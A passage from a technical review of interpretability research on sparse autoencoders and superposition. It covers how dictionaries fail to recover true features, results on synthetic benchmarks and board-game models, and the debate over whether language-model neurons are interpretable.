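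The number of active latents can cause mixing even when $M$ equals $n$. Let two perpendicular features of value 1 fire alone equally often and together on a fraction $c$ of inputs, and let a TopK dictionary with two latents use only one at a time. Each latent then reduces the error by leaning towards the other feature, and the best angle $\varphi$ satisfies

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2c}{1-c} .$$

With $c = 0.1$, the angle is again 6 degrees. The true directions aren't optimal for any $c$ above zero.

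Allowing too many active latents causes a different problem. Suppose four features lie in a plane, one in each direction along its two axes, and only one fires at a time. A TopK dictionary with four latents and one active at a time can reconstruct the data perfectly only if it uses the true directions. With two active at a time, any rotation of those directions reconstructs the data equally well. An L0 above $k$ can therefore leave the directions undetermined, whereas an L0 below $k$ mixes features that occur together. Since $k$ is hard to measure, a researcher can easily make either mistake without noticing.

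Chen and colleagues' practical method, group bias adaptation, avoids the need to choose a single L0. It assigns groups of latents different target firing rates, from as high as 50% to well below 1%, and adjusts the biases to meet them. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, it reconstructed about as well as TopK, and the exact settings mattered little as long as the highest target was high enough. This makes tuning easier, but we can't tell from comparable reconstruction whether the latents mix features less.

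### Optimisation can stop early

Training may also get stuck before it reaches the objective's optimum. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features and two latents. One latent fires for both features and outputs the average of their directions, while the other never fires. Changing only the encoder, without changing which latents fire, doesn't reduce the error, and neither does changing only the decoder. They prove that such traps exist for every achievable way of dividing the features among the latents that gives some latent more than one feature.

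One remedy is to reset dead latents to point towards poorly reconstructed inputs, which lowered the final loss in Tang and colleagues' test on an 8-billion-parameter language model. Another is feature anchoring, which pulls some latents towards known directions, such as the average activation vector of each labelled class of images. Anchoring also reduces the ambiguity of perfect reconstruction, but it needs labels, and the average vector of a class may be a mixture of features.

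### Dense features

Suppose a layer represents a single quantity that varies evenly between 0 and 1 and is almost never zero. The decoder could use one latent for it, with an average penalty of 0.5. But if the offset moves to 0.5, the decoder can split the feature into two latents with opposite directions, one for the amount above the offset and one for the amount below. Each fires half the time, and the average penalty falls to 0.25.

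In general, when the sparsity penalty is small, the best offset is the value that minimises the average distance to the data, which in one dimension is the median. If the feature is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median is that minimum, and Dorrell proves that one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum has exactly two opposite latents. Consistent with this, Dorrell cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that latents in the language model Gemma 2 that fired on 10 to 50% of tokens formed opposite pairs. The pairs disappeared when the latents could be negative, as they can in the identifiable autoencoder of Nelson and colleagues.

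### Curved features

A feature such as the time of day may lie on a circle in activation space, as the days of the week do in language models. Every point on the circle is a different direction, so the penalty favours more and more latents. With evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the average squared error on a circle of radius one is 0.064 for 7 latents, 0.017 for 14 and 0.004 for 28. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so no dictionary size is clearly the right one. With two latents active at a time, four latents pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes reconstruct the circle exactly, but the axes can be at any angle in the circle's plane.

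Nelson and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder as covering a curved surface with flat patches. Under their conditions, including dense sampling of the surface, separate training runs should find the same patches. That would make the dictionary reproducible, but someone would still have to work out which latents belong to the same surface. None of the variants above groups latents this way, because each of their latents has only one direction.

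### Which statistics would have revealed each failure

The table assumes that a forecaster knows $k$, $n$, $m$ and the dictionary settings $M$ and L0, but nothing else about the data.

| Property of the data or dictionary | Predicted failure | Would $k$, $n$ and $m$ have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| One feature fires only when another does | Absorption | No; this requires joint firing rates |
| Two features always fire together in fixed proportion | One latent for their sum | No; this requires joint firing rates |
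| Activation vectors spread around a feature's direction, and $M$ is large | Splitting | No; this requires the shape of the data |
| Features are correlated, and $M$ is below $n$ | Hedging | Partly; $n$ shows that some features lack latents, but not which latents will lean |
| L0 is below $k$ | Features that occur together mix | Yes |
| L0 is above $k$ | Directions may be undetermined | Yes |
| Opposite or cancelling features fire together | Shrinking or vanishing values | Partly; it is likelier when $k$ and $n/m$ are high |
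| A feature is above its minimum on more than half of inputs | An opposite pair of latents | No; the average hides individual firing rates |
| A feature's values lie on a curve | Many latents for one feature | No; this requires the shape of the data |

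## What dictionaries recover when the true features are known

With synthetic data, researchers can count these failures as well as predict them. They choose the features themselves, generate activation vectors from the additive model, train a dictionary on the vectors and compare it with the chosen features. This is an easier test than a trained network, because the synthetic features are directions that add up, and a trained network's features may not be. A forecast that fails on synthetic data is therefore very unlikely to hold for a language model.

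### 256 features in 64 dimensions

Plascencia used the strictest definition of success, in which every feature must have its own latent with a cosine similarity to the feature of at least 0.95. The feature directions were random, and about 8 of the 256 features were active at a time, with values between 1 and 2. In most settings, some features formed parent–child pairs, and the child's firing rate dropped to 1 in 1,024. The dictionaries were standard ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and 256 or 512 latents.

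Only 44 of the 200 runs recovered any features. In total, the runs recovered 215 of a possible 51,200 features, about 180 of them in the one setting with 512 latents. The typical feature's best match was still closer (0.47 to 0.73) than the best match among 256 random directions would be (about 0.34).

The dense codes help explain why reconstruction was still nearly perfect. In the setting without pairs, about 123 latents fired on each input, 15 times the number of true features active. A vector of 64 numbers is easy to reconstruct from 123 directions, even if none of them matches a true feature.

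Plascencia then trained 3,300 more autoencoders with ordinary small-batch training, covering every combination of pairing, penalty and dictionary size in the original plan. None of these recovered all the features either. A third had only 128 latents, too few to recover every feature, which leaves 2,200 that could have succeeded. The best setting recovered 4.6% of the features on average.

Raising the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.003 increased the typical best cosine similarity from 0.47 to 0.73, but raising it further to 0.01 lowered the similarity to 0.58. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents, at a penalty of 0.001, increased the share of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Pairing the features had almost no effect, although the theory of absorption predicts that parent and child features are harder to recover. That may be because so few latents matched any feature. All the runs used the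 same random draw of feature directions, so we don't know how much the results would vary with a different draw.

### The forecast for this experiment

In the setting without pairs, where $n = 256$, $m = 64$ and $k = 8$, only the sparse-optimisation rule predicted success. It requires a width of $2k\ln(n/k) \approx 55$, or about 28 without the factor of 2 that fits simulations, so someone who knew the directions should usually be able to read the features from 64 dimensions. The margin is thin because about 28% of inputs have ten or more active features, and for those the rule with the factor of 2 requires slightly more than 64 dimensions.

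The other two rules are less favourable. Even at the smallest possible coherence, about 0.11, the coherence rule guarantees recovery of only 5 active features. Plascencia drew the directions at random, which typically gives a coherence of about 0.5, and the rule then guarantees recovery of only one. The rule for a single linear map gives a width of about 107, up to an unknown constant.

The linear rule matches the outcome and the sparse-optimisation rule doesn't. The coherence certificate gives no guarantee of success, but it doesn't predict failure either. The match is weak evidence for the linear rule, because that rule is about whether good readouts can read every possible input. These dictionaries had the wrong directions, so they would fail in a layer of any width.

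### Same statistics, opposite results

The experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is much more crowded, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. The features are independent, with values all close to 1. Each dictionary has the correct size and L0. Each true feature's score is its cosine similarity to the nearest latent. This is more lenient than Plascencia's rule because one latent can count for several features.

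When all features fire equally often, TopK recovers 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each input, finds only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent, and the Matryoshka design do about as badly. This is odd because the true number of active features varies between inputs, and BatchTopK can accommodate that variation while TopK can't. The paper suggests that a hard limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions, but it doesn't test this explanation.

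All four designs have the same features, width, sparsity and dictionary size, so no formula based on those numbers alone can predict both results. The width rules also wrongly predict failure in the successful case. At these settings, sparse optimisation requires a width of about 203 and a single linear map about 678, while even the best possible coherence guarantees recovery with at most 5 active features. TopK found nearly every direction in a layer of width 100 with 20 active features.

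This is possible partly because the width rules describe how well someone can read a single activation vector, whereas training uses many vectors, whose interference partly cancels. The directions can therefore be recoverable even when individual readings are poor. Suppose someone took a million inputs and labelled the roughly 6,250 on which one of these features fires. The average activation vector for those inputs, minus the average over all inputs, would point almost exactly along the feature's direction. The error from the other features would be about $\sqrt{20/6250}$, or 6% of the feature's length, which gives a cosine similarity of about 0.998. This calculation doesn't depend on the width. A dictionary's task is much harder because it has no labels, so it has to work out which inputs belong together while it learns the directions.

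In a second version of the data, firing rates range from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, with 20 features still active on average. TopK's recovery drops to 43%, and the other three designs recover 7 to 9%. All four explain about 71% of the variance. Almost all the features they recover are among the most frequent.

The features' firing rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features, which each fire on more than about 3% of inputs, account for 55% of all feature activity. The most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. A dictionary could therefore miss the other 57% of features and lose little more than 1% of the activity, which would barely increase the reconstruction error.

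### More features in the same width

Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) separately varied the number of features and how unevenly they fire. Each activation vector has 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features, which fire independently. The number of features ranges from 3,072 to 12,288, and each dictionary has as many latents as there are features. They trained each design on a million vectors, with three runs per setting, and matched latents to features one to one. The table gives the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs when all firing rates are equal and when they fall in proportion to the feature's rank.

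| Features $n$ | Width for sparse optimisation, $2k\ln(n/k)$ | ReLU, equal rates | ReLU, uneven rates | TopK, equal rates | TopK, uneven rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 472 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 6,144 | 555 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 9,216 | 604 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 12,288 | 639 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Random directions would score about 0.15, so some of these dictionaries learned almost nothing.

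With equal rates, the ReLU results follow the sparse-optimisation rule surprisingly well. As the required width rises from 61% to 83% of the actual width, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.37. Plascencia's ReLU autoencoders recovered almost no features when the required width was 87% of the actual width. However, these are only five settings from two studies, and the TopK results don't fit the pattern. TopK scores only 0.23 when the required width is 79% of the actual width, but in *Sanity Checks* it recovered nearly all the features at 203%. Choi and colleagues' data have three times as many active features as the data in *Sanity Checks*, and the training recipes also differ, but neither study tests which difference matters.

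Uneven firing rates hurt the ReLU autoencoders at every size. Poor training may explain part of this, since at the most uneven rates they reconstruct the vectors less accurately than always guessing the average would. For TopK, the effect depends on the number of features. Uneven rates lower its score from 0.98 to 0.76 with 3,072 features but raise it from 0.18 to 0.36 with 12,288. The score probably rises because the most common features stand out, whereas no feature does when rates are equal. A forecast based only on the average firing rate could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

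An autoencoder can also learn accurate directions but compute an inaccurate code, the set of latent values for each input. With 3,072 features and equal rates, the ReLU autoencoders' directions were nearly perfect, but the average correlation between a latent and its feature's value was 0.83. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary and optimised the code separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.98. For TopK with 12,288 features, it stayed at 0.02 because the directions were wrong.

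Choi and colleagues' own method solves for a sparse code for each input throughout training, then adjusts the sizes of the active latents to undo the shrinkage caused by the penalty. It also discourages latents that fire together from pointing the same way. Recovery was nearly perfect in all 16 settings, including those where the standard designs failed, so the data did contain enough information to find the features. The method takes about ten times as long to train as TopK. Because the features in these tests are independent, near-perfect recovery doesn't show that the method avoids absorption. An earlier attempt at per-input training by Barin Pacela and colleagues failed as the number of features grew, and Choi and colleagues couldn't get it to run stably enough to include in their comparison.

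### Hierarchy and correlation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test that includes some of the structure the others lack. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time and uneven firing rates. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. Features across the whole set are also correlated, but more weakly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the dictionaries 4,096 latents because they expect dictionaries for language models to have fewer latents than the models have features, so at most a quarter of the features can have their own latent.

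The main score measures how well each latent's firing predicts the firing of the true feature closest to it in direction. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). The best design, Matryoshka, reaches about 0.88. Raising the L0 increases recall but lowers precision, and no L0 gives a near-perfect score.

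Supervised probes trained on the same vectors average 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Each probe is a linear map followed by a threshold, so the linear rule applies and would require a width of about 2,000 here. That rule covers the worst possible input and is far too pessimistic for typical ones. The encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder has the same form as the probes, so their results suggest that an autoencoder could do better without a more elaborate encoder, although the probe and autoencoder scores cover somewhat different sets of features.

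Matching pursuit, a more elaborate encoder that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution, gave the best reconstruction of any design in this test but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the layer narrower, so that the directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its match with the features got worse. They conclude that matching pursuit uses chance overlaps between features to reduce the error. Choi and colleagues found that their per-input method improved the match with the true features, but they used independent features and gave every feature a latent. It isn't clear whether the method or the data explains the difference.

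Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied one property of the data at a time. Stronger correlations between features slightly lowered F1 scores but mostly improved reconstruction, which fits the idea that latents mix features that occur together. When the features' values varied more, every design found better directions but had lower F1 scores, because weak activations are hard to distinguish from interference.

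The best architecture is uncertain. *Sanity Checks* reran its four designs on this benchmark, scoring them by the average cosine similarity of the best matches. At an L0 of 20, TopK came first with 0.64 and Matryoshka came last with 0.31, behind BatchTopK and JumpReLU, both of which it had beaten in the original benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had trained Matryoshka with an extra loss to revive latents that stop firing, so differences in training may explain part of the reversal.

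### Board games

Board games make it possible to test dictionaries on trained networks, because a program can label every position. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries on language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The true features are properties such as "there is a knight on f3". People chose these properties, but a probe can check whether the network represents them.

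The study used two scores. Coverage is the average F1 score across properties, using the single latent that best predicts each one. Board reconstruction measures how well the full board can be predicted from all the latents that indicate a property with high precision. Dictionaries for chess models captured board properties far less well than supervised probes did.

Splitting could give a dictionary a low coverage score even if it reconstructs the board well. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and never otherwise. Each has perfect precision but only 25% recall, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. Together they identify the knight every time, but no single latent represents it, so someone who inspected or removed only one of them would be misled.

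Coverage is also a harder test than the main score in *SynthSAEBench*, because it looks for a good latent for each property, while the main score averages over the latents. A dictionary of 4,096 perfect latents would get full marks on that score while missing 12,288 of the 16,384 features. A high average over latents therefore doesn't show how many features have a good latent, which is what someone searching for a particular feature needs to know.

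### Which variables mattered most

The table compares the synthetic results with the two width rules. The figures for the linear rule use 1 for its unknown constant, and some of these settings fall outside the conditions of its theorem.

| Experiment | $n$ | $m$ | $k$ | $M$ | Width for sparse optimisation | Width for one linear map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia, no pairs | 256 | 64 | 8 | 256 | 55 | 107 | Almost no features recovered |
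| *Sanity Checks*, equal rates | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 | 203 | 678 | TopK 99.9%, BatchTopK 0.1% |
| Choi and colleagues, equal rates | 3,072 | 768 | 60 | 3,072 | 472 | 3,460 | Average cosine 0.98 for ReLU and TopK |
| Choi and colleagues, equal rates | 12,288 | 768 | 60 | 12,288 | 639 | 4,680 | ReLU 0.37, TopK 0.18, per-input method near 1 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 4,096 | 420 | 2,030 | Best F1 score 0.88 |

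The choice of architecture and training method mattered most, since it alone could change recovery from almost nothing to almost everything. The number of features and the unevenness of their firing rates came next, and each could turn a nearly perfect dictionary into a poor one. Within the ranges Plascencia tried, the penalty and the dictionary size affected how closely the latents matched the features, but not whether a run succeeded. This ranking is rough because the studies use different scores and none varied everything at once.

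No published formula predicts the recovery rates in the table. The sparse-optimisation rule ranks the ReLU results correctly but fails for TopK, and the linear rule predicts failure everywhere. Two recent theories address related questions. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a bound for when absorption, one kind of failure, should appear. The bound correctly identified the absorption regions in a large sweep of synthetic settings, but it doesn't predict how many features a dictionary will recover. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a dictionary recovers true features even if its loss is only within a constant factor of the best possible. Using this result to forecast recovery would still require knowing that training gets that close.

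Agreement between training runs predicts recovery better than any of these formulas, but it is available only after training. Choi and colleagues compared dictionaries trained from different random starting points. Across their synthetic settings, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with the recovery of directions and 0.99 with the recovery of codes. Researchers can measure this agreement on a real model, whereas they cannot measure recovery. However, when the training objective favours a wrong dictionary, as it does with absorption, separate runs can converge on the same wrong answer. The features in these tests were independent, which made this unlikely.

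## Whether large language and image models use superposition

Researchers have to infer superposition in a trained model, whereas in synthetic tests they build it into the data. The toy models predict some superposition wherever a layer has more rare, useful features than dimensions, but nobody has a full list of a large model's features to check this against. The indirect evidence is mixed. Language models improve with width at about the rate heavy superposition would produce, but recent studies of individual neurons find much less mixing of unrelated concepts than the field expected.

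### Why overlap makes the loss fall as 1/m

A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute much of this fall to superposition. They used Elhage and colleagues' toy model, made some features fire more often than others, and added a training term that controls how many features the network represents.

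Suppose the network gives the $m$ most frequent features a dimension each and drops the rest. The loss then comes from dropped features that fire:

$$L = E[v^2]\sum_{i>m} p_i ,$$

where $v$ is the value of an active feature. If firing rates fall with rank as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1 and far more features than dimensions, the sum is proportional to $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. With an $\alpha$ of 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%.

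If the network represents every feature, in directions that are close to random, doubling its width $m$ halves the loss. With one feature's direction as the first axis of the space, its overlap with a second feature is the first coordinate of the second feature's direction. That direction has length one, so the squares of its $m$ coordinates add up to 1, and the square of the first is $1/m$ on average. When one feature fires, it therefore adds a squared error of about $1/m$ to the reading of each of the others. The ReLU and the bias change the size of the error but not how it depends on $m$. A better arrangement of directions hardly helps, because the Welch bound on the squared overlap is also about $1/m$ when features far outnumber dimensions.

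In toy networks with 10,240 features, the loss under strong superposition fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the hidden dimension, whether the features' firing rates declined exponentially, linearly or as a power of rank. The loss fell faster when the rates declined very steeply. For rates proportional to $\text{rank}^{-\alpha}$, the fitted exponent of the loss was about $\max\{1, 2(\alpha-1)\}$, which exceeds 1 once $\alpha$ is above 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this rule and explained its two extremes, but they didn't derive the point where the loss changes from one to the other.

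### The fit to language models

To compare this with real models, Liu and colleagues treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature. A token's direction is its row in the language model head, the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for each token. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. They then fitted the loss with

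$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0 ,$$

where $L_0$ covers everything that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The exponent $\alpha_m$ came out at $0.91 \pm 0.04$. The published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implies a similar value, $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

Token frequencies in text have an $\alpha$ close to 1. If the models dropped rare tokens, the exponent would therefore be near zero, and the loss would hardly fall with width. An exponent of 0.91 fits strong superposition much better, though it is below the predicted value of 1 by about twice the stated uncertainty.

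This argument depends on tokens being the right features. A head with more than 50,000 rows and at most a few thousand dimensions has to use overlapping directions, whatever the model has learned. The $1/m$ trend in the overlaps isn't specific to trained models either, because rows drawn at random would show it too. The measurement does show that training hasn't bunched the rows together enough to destroy the trend.

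Nobody knows $\alpha$ for features such as "legal language" or "the speaker is being sarcastic". If $\alpha$ were 1.9, a model that dropped rare features and had no superposition would also produce an exponent of about 0.9. The scaling evidence is therefore weak evidence about features in the middle of a network unless their frequencies resemble those of tokens.

Larger models tend to be deeper as well as wider, and the fit can't separate the effects of depth and width. Liu and colleagues argue that the part of the loss due to depth should shrink in step with the part due to width, because designers roughly balance the two. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where models have grown mostly by adding layers. They also mention an earlier theory in which a $1/m$ loss arises without superposition, because many parts of a network do the same task and their noise averages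 out. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with spare capacity.

It is also unclear why language models would represent every token. In the toy model, Liu and colleagues obtained strong superposition with a training term that pushes every feature's vector towards length one. Language models have no such term, and many train with weight decay, which reduces superposition in the toy model. Guo, Liu and Gore, from the same group, later gave a partial answer. They found that toy networks wider than a critical width of about $k\ln(n/k)$ represent every feature, and that the estimated loss then falls as $1/m$. If we counted 100 of 50,000 tokens as active at a time, the critical width would be about 620, which is less than the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. But a language model outputs probabilities for all tokens, so it is hard to define how many are "active".

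### InceptionV1 re-examined

The case for superposition in image models came largely from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Researchers could interpret many of its early neurons but almost none in its last layer. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

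Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the circuit isn't an example of a feature stored in superposition. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts also has a simpler explanation. Cammarata found that it responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

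Cammarata blames the confusing last layer on faults in the architecture, and says weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Because the model size and the training images stayed the same, this is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the original confusion.

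The InceptionV1 result is weaker evidence against superposition in general. The network sorts images into about 1,000 categories, and its last layer has 1,024 neurons, so the toy models wouldn't predict much sharing there if the features are the categories. Cammarata's smaller networks are more informative. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, without combining unrelated things. But if a small network can still distinguish more categories than it has neurons in its last layer, it must use combinations of neurons, and the categories' directions must overlap. Prieto and colleagues' toy networks also gave related words overlapping directions. Cammarata's result is therefore better evidence about which concepts share a neuron than about whether feature directions overlap.

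*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on InceptionV1's early layers found curve detectors that fill gaps in the angles covered by individual neurons. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that each have a single meaning. This suggests that some features are spread over several neurons, even in layers that researchers could already interpret. It doesn't prove superposition, because the angle of a curve varies continuously, and a latent for an angle between those of two curve neurons may only indicate that both neurons are partly active.

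### Neurons in language models

Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and trained a dictionary on a one-layer language model instead. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, while 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The two studies used different models, tools and criteria, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves.

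Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, made more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. For most neurons, one role accounted for all or nearly all of the neuron's effect on the model.

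They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it. Given the description, that model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The simulation test is more demanding, because even a description as vague as "American politics" would distinguish the passages that activate a neuron for one politician from most random text.

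Sparse, readable neurons could be a practical alternative to a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace the causes of a model's outputs. But sparse activity doesn't rule out superposition, because the features that the toy models put in superposition are the rare ones.

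### Unrelated inputs, related outputs

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic, meaning that it mixes unrelated concepts, can depend on whether we judge it by its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, so the neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs. But the program is John the Ripper and the author is John, and the neuron's effect is the same in both cases, adding "John" to the model's output.

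Their figure of about 1% or fewer refers to outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a feed-forward neuron can only add one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. If that vector pointed partly towards "John" and partly towards "volcano", the neuron would contribute both whenever its activation was positive. The low rate is therefore evidence against this kind of mixing. It doesn't conflict with older findings that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, since those studies measured which inputs activate a neuron.

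The result depends on how well a person or program can interpret the output vectors. A vector's most recognisable part might be "John" while a smaller part represents something with no obvious name. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, but a feature such as a particular fact may still correspond to a combination of neurons.

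*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Superposition can also occur in a layer whose neurons are readable. The layer could have a readable neuron for every common feature and store rarer features in combinations of those neurons, and studies that describe neurons one at a time could easily miss them.

### Criticism of the new results

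Several researchers think people have read too much into the findings. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata himself accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, which is the main question for superposition.

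The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining a single prediction would therefore mean examining more neurons in a larger model.

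The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted similar tokens together, but inneratom-ai hasn't tested this explanation on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

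Results of this kind also depend on the text used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second role involving "tornado". A small or uniform sample could easily contain no example of such a role. Superposition makes this more of a concern, because features can share a neuron with little interference when at least one of them is rare.

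### Many neurons, one narrow residual stream

Almost all of the new evidence concerns feed-forward neurons, whereas the scaling evidence comes from the end of the residual stream. Each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers has 14,336 feed-forward neurons, but the model's residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the output vectors of even one layer's neurons can't all be perpendicular. If each neuron represented its own feature, the residual stream would have to carry those features in superposition. Finding readable neurons therefore doesn't rule out superposition in the residual stream.

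For all 458,752 neurons in the model, the Welch bound allows a typical overlap as low as 0.016, so one active neuron would hardly disturb the reading of another. The difficulty is that many neurons are active at once. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. If each of these neurons were a separate feature, the sparse-optimisation rule would require a width of about 14,000 to recover them all, but the model's residual stream has only 5,376 dimensions. Later layers therefore probably don't read every neuron separately. Groups of neurons may contribute to the same feature, in which case the number of neurons is a poor estimate of the number of features.

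Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also distinguishes between the two sites, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not among feed-forward neurons. One reason is that the residual stream is narrower and so needs more compression. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. But that count may depend on the method, just as the number of active latents depends on the dictionary.

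In an article in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers instead describe features in a one-layer language model as being in superposition at the feed-forward output, and more densely in the residual stream. Both accounts predict more superposition in the residual stream, so a forecaster has better grounds for assuming it there than among the neurons.

The idea that features are directions may be too simple. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated third task. Since Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, they may not resemble anything that occurs in normal use. But they show that a language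 model can respond to the length of a vector in ways the additive model doesn't allow.

### What would settle the dispute

The two explanations of polysemantic neurons make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the network but keep the training data the same.

| Change | If unrelated features share neurons for lack of room | If neurons generalise to related concepts |
|---|---|---|
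| Wider feed-forward layer | Fewer unrelated combinations, and previously dropped features appear | Broad neurons divide into more specific ones |
| Narrower feed-forward layer | More unrelated combinations, until the layer drops features | Neurons cover broader but still related concepts |
| Better architecture, same width | Little change, unless the layer now needs different features | Confusing neurons become readable |
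| New training run | Independent features form different combinations | Combinations remain related |

Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 support the last column for changes in size and architecture. Concepts can also share a neuron by accident, which complicates the comparison because accidental sharing also becomes rarer as the layer widens. People who know that two concepts share a neuron may also then find some connection between them. To prevent this, judges would need to rate real combinations mixed with random pairs, without knowing which were which.

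Liu and colleagues predict that doubling the residual stream's width will roughly halve the part of the loss due to interference. They also expect architectures that encourage superposition to perform better at the same width. They think this explains the good results of nGPT, a transformer that keeps its internal vectors at length one, although the design could help for other reasons. A clearer test would vary the width while holding the depth fixed and measure overlaps between features other than tokens.

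None of these tests would show directly whether a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A direct test would need a long list of labelled concepts, such as the properties of a chess position. Researchers would look for concepts that a combination of neurons represents but no single neuron does, then disrupt each combination to see whether later layers use it. If the concepts that pass outnumber the layer's dimensions and can vary independently, the layer uses superposition. The car circuit in InceptionV1 once seemed to contain a combination that later layers use, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

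## What dictionaries recover in language models

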